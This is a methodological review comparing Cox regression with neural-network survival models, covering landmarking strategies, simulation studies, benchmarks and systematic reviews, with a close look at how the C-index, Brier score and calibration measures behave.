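Strict landmarking trains a separate model for each chosen time, or landmark, using only patients who are still at risk and only their measurements up to that time. This makes the training data resemble what a doctor will have when making a prediction. Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic prediction of survival using multivariate functional principal component analysis*, compared it with "relaxed" landmarking, which summarises the markers using complete histories. Strict landmarking prevents later measurements from leaking into the model, but it discards a lot of data. Of the 1,390 people De Swart and colleagues started with from an Alzheimer's study, only 583 were still at risk after three years and 301 after four, which is very few for training a neural network.

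Super landmarking extends the landmark supermodel to neural networks and other flexible methods. The training set contains a separate record for each landmark a patient reached, with only the information available up to that landmark, and one model learns from all the records. The model can therefore still learn from the early histories of patients who later died. With many landmarks, the training set becomes large and repetitive, which slows training.

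Random landmarking, which de Swart and colleagues introduced, suits the way neural networks train. In every pass through the data, the computer picks one visit at random for each patient and temporarily deletes everything after it, so the network trains on histories of many lengths without the training set growing. In their simulations, strict landmarking was often the best strategy. Super and random landmarking often did better on the Alzheimer's data, which had fewer visits per person on average than the simulations and more censored follow-up (83% of participants, compared with 33 to 48%).

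De Swart and colleagues warn that random landmarking can still leave a mismatch between the patients in training and those at risk. This mismatch can be large. Suppose 50 of 100 patients die after two visits and the other 50 survive to have ten. At the first visit, the true risk of an early death is 50%. But random selection picks the first visit for half of the patients who die early and only a tenth of the others, so the records cut off at that visit come from 25 patients who die early and 5 who don't. A network that fits these records closely would estimate a risk of 83%. Weighting each shortened record by the patient's number of visits would restore the correct 50%.

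## Which model recovers the true risk in simulations?

In a simulation, researchers know every patient's true risk because they choose the formula that produces it. With real patients, they see only who died and when. Simulations also let researchers change one thing at a time, such as the shape of the baseline hazard, to find out why a model fails.

The researcher chooses a hazard and calculates each artificial patient's survival curve from it. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the patient dies when her curve falls to that number. With a constant hazard of 0.1 per year, a draw of 0.61 means death after about five years and a draw of 0.90 means death after about one. Another random draw sets the end of her follow-up, and she is censored if it comes before her death. The models learn from the follow-up times and covariates, as they would with real patients.

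Knowing the true risk allows a sharper test than the Brier score. If a patient's true risk is $p$ and a model predicts $q$, her expected squared error is

$$p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

The Brier score combines chance, which no model can remove, with the error in the predicted risk. For a true risk of 20%, the correct prediction scores 0.16 on average and a prediction of 30% scores 0.17, so an error that could change a treatment barely affects the score. In a simulation, researchers can calculate the error in the predicted risk directly, but many still rely on the measures they would use for real patients. For example, *A comprehensive simulation study evaluating the predictive performance of Cox proportional hazards* (Otieno, Häggström and Eriksson, 2026) compared Cox regression with DeepSurv and two tree-based methods using the C-index and the integrated Brier score. Hu and Nan, by contrast, plot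 predicted survival curves against the true ones.

*A scoping methodological review of simulation studies comparing statistical and machine learning* (Smith, Sweeting and colleagues, 2022) looked for earlier comparisons of this kind. *Comparing the performance of statistical, machine learning, and deep learning algorithms* (Billichová, Coan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the review found ten, but no clearly best model. The results depend heavily on how far the simulated hazard departs from Cox's formula.

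### When Cox's formula is correct

Rossi and colleagues generated three artificial datasets with 20 covariates each. In the first, eight covariates had linear effects, the hazards were proportional, and the baseline hazard was irregular because it came from random noise. Cox regression had the best C-index, and it did as well with 300 training patients as with 2,400. The network SurvTRACE came close. Deep Survival Machines, DeepHit and FastCPH (a network that assumes proportional hazards) did significantly worse with 300 patients and never outperformed Cox regression. These networks have to learn from the data that the effects are linear, which Cox regression assumes from the start.

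Billichová and colleagues simulated the time until people with normal cognition develop mild cognitive impairment, using ten covariates modelled on an American Alzheimer's database. The hazards were proportional and the baseline hazard was constant. They created 50 datasets of each size and trained the models on 80% of the patients.

| Patients | C-index: Cox | C-index: DeepSurv | Integrated Brier score: Cox | Integrated Brier score: DeepSurv |
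|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.713 | 0.684 | 0.133 | 0.143 |
| 500 | 0.724 | 0.702 | 0.125 | 0.114 |
| 2,000 | 0.731 | 0.726 | 0.111 | 0.087 |
| 6,000 | 0.730 | 0.731 | 0.103 | 0.077 |

DeepSurv needed data on thousands of patients to rank them as well as Cox regression did. Its advantage in Brier score is harder to believe. By the formula above, a gap of 0.026 at 6,000 patients would mean that the Cox model's probabilities were typically wrong by at least 16 percentage points. That is implausible for a model with the correct formula and 4,800 training patients, especially as DeepSurv ranked patients no better. The paper also gives the gap as 0.86 percentage points in the text but 2.6 in the table. The gap more likely comes from a difference in how the software calculated the survival curves or scores than from a real advantage for DeepSurv.

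The same simulations help isolate the effect of the baseline hazard. Billichová and colleagues wrongly describe Cox regression as assuming a constant baseline, and they expected it to do worse when survival times followed a Weibull curve. With 500 patients, its C-index changed only from 0.724 to 0.716 and its integrated Brier score from 0.125 to 0.127. This result and the irregular baseline in Rossi and colleagues' data support the theoretical point that an unknown baseline shape does not by itself give a neural network an advantage.

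Missing information affected the C-index much more than the choice of model did. When Billichová and colleagues withheld cognitive status from the models, with 2,000 patients, the C-index fell from 0.731 to 0.656 for Cox regression and from 0.726 to 0.650 for DeepSurv, so the neural network did not make up for the missing covariate.

### Mild departures from proportional hazards

Kantidakis, Biganzoli and colleagues (2021), in *A Simulation Study to Compare the Predictive Performance of Survival Neural Networks*, based their artificial patients on data from 422 participants in a trial for osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. The five covariates were treatment, sex, age, response to chemotherapy and whether surgeons had removed the whole tumour. Survival times followed a log-normal distribution:

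$$\log T=\mu+\beta x+\sigma\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random variation from a standard normal distribution. In this formula a covariate stretches or shortens survival time instead of multiplying the hazard. If $\beta x=0.69$, for example, the patient lives about twice as long as she would if it were zero. The ratio between two patients' hazards then changes over time, so Cox's formula is wrong. The departure was probably small, since an overall test on the original trial data found no significant violation of proportional hazards.

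Kantidakis and colleagues compared an ordinary Cox model with two versions of PLANN, the network that predicts a hazard for each time interval. For each scenario, they created 1,000 datasets with 250 or 1,000 patients and 20, 40, 61 or 80% censoring. They trained the models on half of each dataset. With 250 patients and 61% censoring, the training half contained only about 49 deaths.

The models were about equally accurate. With 1,000 patients and 61% censoring, the two networks had C-indexes of 0.633 and 0.637 and integrated Brier scores of 0.124 and 0.123. Cox regression did slightly better on both measures. With less censoring, the Brier scores of all three models were similar.

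The models differed more clearly in calibration. Kantidakis and colleagues compared predicted survival with Kaplan–Meier estimates in four groups of test patients. With 1,000 patients, Cox regression had clearly smaller errors in every scenario except the one with 20% censoring, where the difference was minimal. At five years and 61% censoring, the networks' mean squared errors were 0.006 and 0.008, so their predictions typically differed from the Kaplan–Meier estimates by 8 to 9 percentage points, though part of this is chance variation in the Kaplan–Meier curves. Cox regression did better even though the data did not come from a Cox model. A plausible reason is that it had only five coefficients to estimate and Breslow's estimator sets the overall level of risk from the observed deaths.

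With 250 patients, the calibration errors were almost the same for all models, and the original PLANN did slightly better at 61% censoring. This is weak evidence that networks are well calibrated in small studies, because each group contained only about 31 test patients. If true five-year survival is 60%, the observed figure in a group that small will typically be off by about 9 percentage points by chance, which is enough to hide a real difference between models. Comparing the predictions with the known true risks would have removed this noise.

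*Comparison of the Cox Proportional Hazards Model and Random Survival Forest Algorithm* also found that the calibration of Cox regression improved with sample size, but the improvement was less clear for the random survival forest.

Billichová and colleagues tested a different departure from proportional hazards by simulating survival times from a log-logistic distribution. Hazard ratios then fade towards 1, as they do in the simulations used to pretrain SurvICL. With 500 patients, Cox regression had a higher C-index than DeepSurv (0.673 versus 0.626) and a better Brier score. DeepSurv could not model the fading effects because it also assumes proportional hazards. It also had many more weights to estimate.

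### Curved effects and interactions

The second dataset from Rossi and colleagues kept proportional hazards but used a complicated formula for the log hazard ratio:

$$x_1+x_2x_3+\cos(6x_4).$$

A Cox model with straight-line effects can represent only the first term. A high $x_2$ raises the hazard when $x_3$ is positive and lowers it when $x_3$ is negative, so its average effect is zero. The cosine has no overall upward or downward trend either. The Cox model therefore captures almost none of the effect of three of the four covariates that influence the hazard.

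With 300 training patients, however, Cox regression had the best C-index, because the flexible models had too little data to learn the pattern. The table shows the smallest training size that Rossi and colleagues report at which each flexible model had a higher C-index than Cox regression.

| Training patients | Methods that had newly overtaken Cox regression |
|---|---|
| 300 | None |
| 600 | Gradient-boosted trees |
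| 1,200 | SurvTRACE, FastCPH |
| 2,400 | Deep Survival Machines, DeepHit, random survival forest |

The flexible models were still improving at 2,400 patients, while Cox regression had stopped. In every sample, 30% of patients had censored follow-up, so 1,200 patients had about 840 events. Real studies may need larger samples, because Rossi and colleagues deliberately made the data highly predictable. The covariates largely determined when each event happened, whereas real patients with the same recorded covariates often die at very different times. That randomness makes a complicated pattern harder to learn.

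A weaker interaction made almost no difference. Billichová and colleagues let the effect of cognitive status depend on sex. In their most extreme version, an abnormal result multiplied the hazard by 1.77 in men and by 1.20 in women. With 2,000 patients, Cox regression without the interaction had a C-index of 0.734, and DeepSurv had one of 0.733. But ranking is an insensitive test here, because a shared hazard ratio can leave the order of patients almost unchanged while overstating the risk for women with an abnormal result and understating it for men with one.

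Kantidakis and colleagues describe two earlier simulations that were more favourable to PLANN, though neither reported calibration. In one, PLANN performed best when covariates had non-linear effects. In the other, it was recommended for complex interactions or heavy censoring.

### When effects change over time

Islam and colleagues gave their case-base network a harder problem, with 5,000 patients, three covariates and 10% random censoring. The log hazard was

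$$\log h(t)=s(t)-5z_1-z_2+z_3+0.001\,z_1t-z_2z_3,$$

where $s(t)$ is a complex baseline taken from a spline fitted to 686 women with breast cancer. The effect of $z_1$ changes over time, and $z_2$ and $z_3$ interact. The Cox model received neither of these terms. For comparison, Islam and colleagues also fitted a regression with exactly the right terms and baseline.

They measured accuracy with the index of prediction accuracy, which is one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to that of a Kaplan–Meier curve. A value of zero means the model is no better than giving every patient the average risk, and a negative value means it is worse.

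| Model | 25% of follow-up | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | 0.56 | 0.41 | −0.53 | −1.87 |
| DeepSurv | 0.65 | 0.40 | −0.16 | −1.02 |
| DeepHit | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Case-base network | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Correctly specified regression | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Cox regression was useful in the first half of follow-up but failed badly later. By the end, its squared error was 2.87 times that of the Kaplan–Meier curve. The likely cause is the two terms missing from the model, the interaction and the changing effect. The complex baseline cannot explain the error, because Breslow's estimator can follow any shape. DeepSurv can learn the interaction but not the changing effect, and it also failed late in follow-up, so the changing effect probably caused much of the late error.

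The case-base network came close to the correct regression in accuracy without needing its terms specified in advance, which is an advantage when the formula is unknown. But the correct regression was at least as accurate at all four times, and its lead was largest at the end, when few patients remained. Cox regression fell short because its formula left out effects it could have included.

The simulated effects were also unusually strong. At the start of follow-up, two patients who differed only in $z_1$ had hazards that differed almost 150-fold. At the end of follow-up, the case-base network ranked patients almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a measure similar to the C-index. Few clinical models score nearly as high, so the network's advantage is unlikely to be as large in real patients.

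Rossi and colleagues' third dataset departs furthest from proportional hazards. They divided follow-up into 16 equal intervals and gave each interval its own covariate. The probability of an event in interval $i$ was

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(16x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{16}\exp(16x_j)}.$$

The factor of 16 means that the largest covariate almost determines when the event happens. If a patient's highest value is 1.8 in interval 3 and her second highest is 1.5 in interval 12, the event is about 120 times as likely in interval 3. On Antolini's version of the C-index, which allows for crossing curves, Cox regression reached 0.66 and SurvTRACE 0.90. Cox regression could still partly rank patients, probably because high values of the early covariates mean early events and high values of the late ones mean late events.

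SurvTRACE was the best model at every training size, including 300, and stopped improving at about 1,200 patients. A random survival forest almost matched it at 300 patients but fell behind from 600. Deep Survival Machines did worse than Cox regression with 300 patients, even though it can represent non-proportional hazards and Cox regression had the wrong formula. SurvTRACE did well with few patients partly because the simulated risk followed a strong, nearly noise-free rule, which a network can learn from relatively little data.

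### When measurements change during follow-up

Lu and He simulated studies in which some covariates changed between visits. They compared Cox regression with a random survival forest that used only the first measurements and a single survival tree that used the updated ones. The table gives the average C-index across 100 datasets for each setting. The first three settings had 1,000 patients and the last had 300.

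| True hazard | Censoring | Cox, updated values | Cox, first values | Forest, first values | Tree, updated values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox formula, one changing covariate matters | 20% | 0.696 | 0.681 | 0.671 | 0.615 |
| Cox formula, only fixed covariates matter | 22% | 0.690 | 0.692 | 0.690 | 0.671 |
| Step pattern in two changing covariates | 10% | 0.481 | 0.500 | 0.613 | 0.601 |
| Hazard proportional to a sum of covariates | 17% | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.597 | 0.584 |

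When Cox's formula was correct, updated measurements helped the Cox model considerably. When predicting who would have the event by time 6 from measurements up to time 3, the model scored 0.756 with updates and 0.701 without them, on the same kind of ranking measure that Islam and colleagues used. The tree also had the updates but scored only 0.711, because it must approximate a smooth effect with steps.

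In the third setting, the true hazard was a step function of two covariates that changed over time. These divided patients into nine regions with hazard ratios between 0.1 and 3. Cox regression with linear effects ranked patients no better than chance. The tree could represent the steps, but its results varied widely between datasets. Lu and He suggest that it would need about 2,000 patients to become stable. In the last setting, none of the four models had the right formula, but they performed about equally. With 300 patients, the error from a slightly wrong formula may be too small to detect.

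Lu and He left out neural networks because they expected them to need more patients than a typical clinical trial has. They cite Billichová and colleagues' finding that DeepSurv needed about 6,000 patients to match Cox regression. But in that simulation Cox's formula was correct, and the two models' C-indexes already differed by only 0.005 at 2,000 patients. So 6,000 is not a general minimum for networks, and Lu and He's results for trees don't show how networks would perform.

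Hu and Nan (2023) directly tested a network with changing covariates in *Conditional Distribution Function Estimation Using Neural Networks for Censored and Uncensored Data*. They simulated 100 datasets of 3,000 patients, with two changing covariates, three fixed covariates and a baseline hazard that rose steeply over time. Their network estimates the log hazard from the current time and covariate values. They compared its average predicted survival curves with the true curves for nine sets of covariates.

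In the first setting all effects were straight lines on the log hazard scale, and about 20% of patients had censored follow-up. Both the Cox model and the network recovered the true curves well. In the second, censoring was about 50% and the log hazard ratio was

$$2x_1(t)^2+2x_2(t)+2x_3x_4+2x_5.$$

The network still followed the true curves closely, while the Cox model was severely biased. The hazards fit Cox's general formula as well as before, but the Cox model failed because it included $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ as separate linear terms instead of the square and the product. The effects were again very strong. In the first setting, $x_4$ ranged from 0 to 5 and each extra unit multiplied the hazard by 7.4, so the hazard differed more than 20,000-fold between patients at the two extremes.

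Hu and Nan's later study, which introduced DeepONet for survival prediction, let the hazard depend on a covariate's entire past:

$$h(t)=0.05\exp\left(w+z+0.01\int_0^t x(s)\,ds+0.01\,z\int_0^t x(s)^2\,ds\right).$$

The baseline hazard was constant, so any difficulty came from the accumulated effects. Hu and Nan trained the network on 2,000 patients and used another 2,000 to decide when to stop training. They repeated this 200 times with about 20% censoring. On average, DeepONet's curves nearly matched the true ones for four sets of covariates, while a Cox model that used only the current value of $x$ was clearly biased. With 1,000 patients in total and about 40% censoring, DeepONet's bias was slightly larger.

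Average curves can hide large errors in individual datasets because errors in opposite directions cancel. A hospital has only one dataset, so the spread of the curves also matters. A version of DeepONet suited to sequences had a slightly narrower spread than the standard one. Hu and Nan also chose its settings using additional simulated datasets, which is impossible with real patients. In both of their studies, the network receives the complete course of each covariate, so they test whether it recovers the hazard along a known course. De Swart and colleagues' simulations instead test predictions from past measurements alone.

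### Would a better Cox model have closed the gap?

In most of the simulations where a network clearly won, the Cox model lacked terms that Cox regression can include.

| Simulation | What the Cox model lacked | Could an analyst add it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rossi and colleagues, curved effects | A product and a wave-shaped effect | The product easily, the wave only with a very flexible spline |
| Rossi and colleagues, 16 intervals | Effects tied to particular intervals | Partly, with coefficients that vary over time |
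| Islam and colleagues | A product and a changing effect | Yes |
| Hu and Nan, 2023 | A square and a product | Yes |
| Hu and Nan, DeepONet | Running totals of the covariate's history | Yes, as two time-varying covariates |

In the DeepONet simulation, for example, an analyst could enter the running totals of $x$ and $zx^2$ as time-varying covariates, and the simulated hazard would then follow Cox's formula exactly. The wave in Rossi and colleagues' data is harder to fit because it rises and falls almost four times between $x_4=-2$ and $x_4=2$, so a spline with the usual few knots would miss most of it. A blood marker whose effect on risk reverses that often would be very unusual.

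But an analyst who already knew the correct terms would have little need for a neural network. A Cox model whose splines, interactions and time-varying effects the analyst selects from the data would be a more realistic competitor than either the plain Cox model or the correct formula. Rossi and colleagues included a penalised Cox model, but only with straight-line effects. *Neural Network for Correlated Survival Outcomes Using Frailty Model* includes Cox models with all two-way interactions in its simulation, but still without curved effects.

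A Cox model with terms selected from the data might not match the correct formula, because selection can also pick up chance patterns. In Islam and colleagues' simulation, the case-base network scored 0.27 at the end of follow-up, compared with −1.87 for the plain Cox model and 0.34 for the correct regression. A Cox model with terms selected from the same data could have scored higher or lower than the network.

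## Are neural models more accurate than Cox when each patient is measured once?

A real patient's true risk is unknown, so researchers test models on patients held back from training. Most of these comparisons use covariates recorded once, at the start of follow-up. Neural models and Cox regression usually rank these patients about equally well. Which method gives more accurate probabilities varies more, depending on how researchers tune the networks and how much data they have.

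### Two benchmarks with different conclusions

Burk and colleagues found no model significantly better than ordinary Cox regression, but they left out neural networks. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) compared five neural networks with five other methods, and called the consensus that Cox regression remains competitive "an artifact of narrow evaluation conventions". The networks were DeepSurv, Cox-Time, DeepHit, SurvTRACE and CoxKAN, which is related to DeepSurv and learns curves that an analyst can write out as a formula. The other methods were ordinary Cox regression, penalised Cox regression, a random survival forest and two methods that build many decision trees in sequence.

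| | Burk and colleagues | Dening and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 19, none neural | 10, five neural |
| Datasets | 34 | 49 |
| Subjects per dataset | 137 to 52,422 | 26 to 100,000 |
| Covariates | Always fewer than subjects | 3 to 15,500, sometimes more than subjects |
| Minimum number of events | 100 | None |
| Tuning targets | Harrell's C-index, integrated Brier score | Antolini's C-index, integrated Brier score, error in predicted survival times |

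Both benchmarks include non-medical data. About one in six of Dening and colleagues' datasets came from other fields, including loan repayment, unemployment and cancelled subscriptions to a music service. The study used only covariates with a single value per subject, so its results don't apply to patients whose creatinine is measured repeatedly. The Cox models in both benchmarks also had only linear effects and no interactions, so a more flexible Cox model may have achieved some of the networks' advantage.

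Failed runs affected both comparisons, mainly on large datasets, where flexible methods have the most to gain. When a method ran out of time or memory, Burk and colleagues gave it the score of a Kaplan–Meier curve. This rule favoured ordinary Cox regression, which never failed. The oblique random survival forest, one of only two methods that ranked above Cox regression on the Brier score, failed every run on datasets with 26,574 and 52,422 subjects. When Dening and colleagues ranked methods by dataset size, a method that failed on a large dataset came last on it, which favoured methods that could finish.

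### How much depends on the model?

Dening and colleagues used a regression model to estimate the sources of the differences in accuracy. For the C-index, 67.4% of the variation came from differences between datasets that the recorded dataset features could not explain. Some outcomes are easier to predict than others, whatever the method. Another 23% came from the choice of method, the tuning target and four dataset features: size, number of covariates, length of follow-up and share of censored subjects.

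These choices and features explained 52.6% of the variation in the integrated Brier score and 70.9% of the variation in calibration. Dening and colleagues measured calibration with X-CAL, a continuous version of D-calibration that is lower when patients are spread more evenly across the bands of predicted survival. They concluded that discrimination depends mostly on the data and calibration mostly on the model. But the 70.9% includes both dataset features and the choice of model, and censoring strongly affects X-CAL, so the figure doesn't show how much an analyst could improve calibration by choosing a different method.

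### Tuning for ranking or for probabilities

Dening and colleagues provide a more direct test. They ran every method three times on each dataset, tuning its settings by a different measure each time. The table shows the estimated effect of tuning by the integrated Brier score instead of the C-index. Negative numbers in the last two columns are improvements.

| Method | Change in C-index | Change in integrated Brier score | Change in calibration error (X-CAL) |
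|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised Cox regression | −0.009 | −0.002 | −15% |
| DeepSurv | +0.009 | −0.020 | −27% |
| Cox-Time | +0.002 | −0.020 | −42% |
| DeepHit | −0.001 | −0.032 | −53% |
| SurvTRACE | +0.002 | −0.068 | −86% |
| CoxKAN | −0.006 | −0.005 | −8% |

Four of the five networks gave much better probabilities, and their ranking hardly changed. For the fifth, CoxKAN, and for penalised Cox regression, the changes in the last two columns were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. DeepHit's Brier score improved by 0.032. Because the Brier score rises with the squared error of the predicted risk, this means that DeepHit's probabilities were typically wrong by at least 18 percentage points when the C-index guided the tuning.

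The C-index doesn't detect such errors because it doesn't take the size of the predicted risks into account. DeepHit's ranking loss may have added to the errors. Dening and colleagues' search included a version with a heavy ranking term and a version without it. Tuning for the Brier score probably selected the second version more often, though they don't report which version was selected.

Tuning for the Brier score does not guarantee that a network will beat Cox regression. Alberge and colleagues tuned their models this way, and Cox regression still came second among 21 methods on that score. But when researchers tune networks for ranking and then find that their probabilities are poor, the result is partly due to the tuning.

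Predicted survival times were even more sensitive to the tuning measure. When Dening and colleagues chose settings by the C-index, DeepSurv predicted survival times more accurately than a Kaplan–Meier curve on only 20% of datasets, compared with 69% for penalised Cox regression. When they tuned for the error in survival times instead, these figures rose to 55% and 86%. SurvTRACE did about as well as Cox regression, at 87%.

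### Small and large datasets

DeepHit's rank changed most with dataset size. With settings chosen by the integrated Brier score, it ranked near the bottom on datasets with fewer than 5,000 subjects and first on larger ones. Dening and colleagues report that DeepHit, DeepSurv and XGBoost, a tree-based method, consistently outperformed the Cox models on large datasets. This result is the best evidence so far that networks can improve on standard Cox regression when each patient is measured once.

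This result comes from few datasets, however. Only nine of the 49 had at least 5,000 subjects, and three of those concerned loans, hard drives and music subscriptions. The other six were medical and included 54,724 intensive care patients, 14,065 men with prostate cancer and 8,873 seriously ill hospital patients. An average rank also doesn't measure how much more accurate the best method was. In a preliminary run on the hard drive data, DeepSurv's C-index was only about 1% higher than that of penalised Cox regression, and DeepSurv took 2.25 hours instead of seven minutes.

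A hospital could not apply the figure of 5,000 as a threshold to its own data, because it counts subjects and a model learns mostly from events. About 94% of the men with prostate cancer had censored follow-up, which leaves roughly 800 events. The hospital dataset was smaller but had about 6,000 events. A network that does well on the hospital data might have too few events to learn from in the prostate cancer data.

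Dening and colleagues still recommend penalised Cox regression as the default for small and mid-sized datasets, so their criticism of the consensus applies mainly to large datasets, and many clinical studies are much smaller. Their benchmark may have been slightly unfair to the networks on small datasets. After choosing the settings, they retrained the Cox models and two of the tree-based methods on all the training data, but for the networks they had to hold back a fifth of it to decide when to stop training.

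Having many covariates made the networks' probabilities less accurate. When the number of covariates rose by one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, the integrated Brier scores of DeepHit, SurvTRACE and CoxKAN worsened by 0.020 to 0.027. This is a problem for genetic studies, which may have thousands of measurements from a few hundred patients. Penalised Cox regression and the random survival forest remained reliable on such data.

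Stronger regularization might make the networks more accurate. In a separate experiment with 295 subjects and 4,912 covariates, Dening and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training. Without dropout, DeepHit had an integrated Brier score of 0.251, about what it would get by giving everyone a 50% chance of survival at all times. With 65% of the units switched off, its score improved to 0.226. DeepSurv's score improved from 0.200 to 0.169. The networks in the main benchmark used at most 20% dropout, so their accuracy on such data may have been underestimated. But the benefit of dropout is uncertain because the scores varied a lot between test subsets and the experiment used only one dataset.

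### Why heavy censoring makes calibration look better

Calibration tests are less likely to detect errors when most patients are censored. Dening and colleagues tested D-calibration on datasets with at most 40% censoring and on others with at least 80%. The table shows how often the test rejected each model as poorly calibrated.

| Method | At most 40% censored | At least 80% censored |
|---|---|---|
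| Penalised Cox regression | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSurv | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepHit | 33.8% | 13.3% |

These models may not have given better probabilities on the second group of datasets. D-calibration splits each censored patient's count across the bands of predicted survival still possible for that patient, in the proportions expected if the model is right. This makes the counts in the ten bands look more equal, even if the model's probabilities are wrong.

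Suppose a model underestimates early deaths, so that 15% of patients, instead of the expected 10%, die while their predicted survival is still above 90%. The other deaths are spread evenly over the remaining nine bands. The table compares 1,000 patients who all die under observation with 1,000 patients of whom 800 leave at the start. The test statistic adds up the squared differences from the expected 100 patients per band, each divided by 100. The model fails the test if this value is above 16.9.

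| | Top band | Each other band | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 observed deaths | 150 | 94.4 | 27.8 |
| 200 observed deaths, 800 censored | 30 + 80 = 110 | 18.9 + 80 = 98.9 | 1.1 |

The model is equally wrong in both cases but fails the test only in the first, partly because the second has fewer deaths. The 200 deaths alone would give a statistic of 5.6, which is also a pass, and the censored patients reduce it to 1.1. This reduction is largest when patients are censored at the very start, because those who leave later are divided among fewer bands.

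Dening and colleagues' two groups of datasets also differed in other ways, and only nine datasets had at least 80% censoring, so the exact rejection rates are uncertain. However, X-CAL scores also improved as censoring increased after they adjusted for dataset size, number of covariates and length of follow-up. They conclude that X-CAL is still useful for comparing models on the same data, but its absolute value is unreliable under heavy censoring. Passing is weak evidence of good calibration in a study where, for example, 90% of patients are still alive when follow-up ends.

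Burk and colleagues had similar difficulty deciding which models were well calibrated. Random survival forests did well on D-calibration but less well on a measure that compares the total numbers of predicted and observed events. Two penalised Cox models did well on the second measure. Burk and colleagues describe both sets of results as experimental.

### Three patient datasets

Rossi and colleagues tested eight models on their artificial datasets and on three medical ones. FLChain covers 6,524 people who had a blood test for an immune protein. The other two cover breast cancer patients, 3,668 in GBSG2 and 1,903 in METABRIC.

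On FLChain, almost all the models, including Cox regression, ranked people about equally well, though SurvTRACE and Deep Survival Machines were slightly better on average. On GBSG2, models that allow curved effects had a slight advantage. The difference was clearer only on METABRIC, where models that don't assume proportional hazards had the best C-indexes, but only on Antolini's version. On Harrell's version, which can misjudge models whose survival curves cross, they were level with the others.

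Even on METABRIC, the Brier scores differed little between models. If the networks captured effects that change over time, this improved the predicted probabilities only slightly. That is compatible with the better C-index, because small changes in risk can reorder patients whose risks are close together.

DeepHit had poor Brier scores in this study but ranked first on Dening and colleagues' large datasets. Much of this apparent conflict is probably because Rossi and colleagues chose every model's settings by Antolini's C-index, which tends to make DeepHit's probabilities less accurate, and because two of their three patient datasets had fewer than 5,000 people. DeepHit also took the longest to tune, needing 19 hours on FLChain, while Cox regression needed only a few minutes.

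Rossi and colleagues suggest starting with penalised Cox regression, boosted trees and SurvTRACE, since the other methods offered no compelling advantage. This is a reasonable shortlist for testing, but results from only three patient datasets are weak evidence for preferring any one of the three methods.

### What reviews of cancer studies found

Reviews cover many more patients than a single comparison, but they depend on how well the original researchers tested their models. In *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer*, O'Donnell, Cronin and colleagues (2025) examined 196 studies and reported that machine learning predicted survival better than Cox regression for every cancer type except cervical cancer. Their search ended in February 2023, so the result doesn't cover models published since then.

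The result also covers more than neural networks, because O'Donnell and colleagues counted random survival forests, boosted trees and even penalised Cox regression as machine learning. Only 39 studies reported C-indexes for overall survival in a form they could compare. In those studies, the best model was usually one the researchers had introduced themselves. O'Donnell and colleagues warn that this may reflect bias in study design or publication.

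Some studies had serious errors. In nine of them, researchers chose covariates using the outcomes of all patients, including those later set aside for testing. This makes a model look more accurate than it is, because the test patients have already helped to build it. Another 13 studies did not make clear whether covariates were chosen before or after the test group was set aside. Eleven did not validate their models at all.

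Where the studies were large, the gains could still be small. O'Donnell and colleagues include results from a 2021 study by Shengqiang Chi and colleagues on four cancers:

| Cancer | Patients | C-index: Cox regression | C-index: deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | 11,098 | 0.771 | 0.782 |
| Lung | 28,927 | 0.707 | 0.728 |
| Breast | 154,401 | 0.791 | 0.809 |
| Prostate | 181,249 | 0.801 | 0.805 |

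The deep model was better each time, but its lead was smallest in the largest group. More data helps a network only if the covariates contain patterns that Cox regression misses.

Unlike O'Donnell and colleagues, Huang, Bazzazzadehgan and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Comparison of machine learning methods versus traditional Cox regression for survival prediction* that the two approaches performed similarly. They found 21 observational studies of cancer survival that compared the two, and pooled the seven that reported a ranking measure with a confidence interval. The standardised difference was 0.01 in favour of machine learning, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.03.

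An earlier review of survival prediction from routine patient data, *Application of machine learning in predicting survival outcomes involving real-world data* (2023), looked much more favourable to machine learning. It counted 17 studies that compared machine learning with Cox regression, and 15 reported that machine learning did better. But this count gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one, and researchers may be less likely to publish a new model that fails to beat the old one. Pooling the differences gives a better idea of the size of the gain, although publication bias can affect the pooled result too.

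The pooled result also doesn't test neural networks directly. Of the 21 studies that Huang and colleagues reviewed, 16 used random survival forests and only eight used deep learning. A neural network could do better than average in a particular disease without changing the pooled figure much.

None of these reviews can show whether networks give more reliable probabilities than Cox models. Of the 196 cancer studies, 163 reported a C-index, but only 49 (25%) assessed calibration. Even that count is too high, because O'Donnell and colleagues counted the Brier score as a calibration measure, although it also depends on how well a model ranks patients. Of the eight earlier benchmarks that Dening and colleagues list, only the one by Burk and colleagues measured calibration separately, and it included no networks.

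### Heart disease and the Pooled Cohort Equations

An older study, *Comparison of State-of-the-Art Neural Network Survival Models* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), did examine calibration, and it gave the Cox model the same covariates as the networks. It compared the Pooled Cohort Equations with DeepSurv, Nnet-survival and Cox-nnet, a smaller network that also uses Cox's formula. The Pooled Cohort Equations are four Cox models, one each for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. American doctors have used them to estimate the ten-year risk of a first heart attack, stroke or death from heart disease. The study also tested a Cox model that could include any interaction between two covariates.

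Deng and colleagues trained the models on 23,216 people from five American studies. All the models used the same seven covariates, including age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. In repeated tests on people from these studies who were held out of training, DeepSurv was the most accurate model at ranking risk among white men and among Black women. It tied with the Cox model with interactions among white women, and the Pooled Cohort Equations were the most accurate among Black men.

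Deng and colleagues then tested the models on 4,259 people from a sixth, more recent study called MESA. Networks had the highest C-index in three of the four groups, but the difference from the Pooled Cohort Equations was statistically significant only for DeepSurv in Black women. They concluded that the networks offered no clinically meaningful improvement. They suggest that these seven risk factors were already well understood and often have nearly linear effects, which left little for a network to learn.

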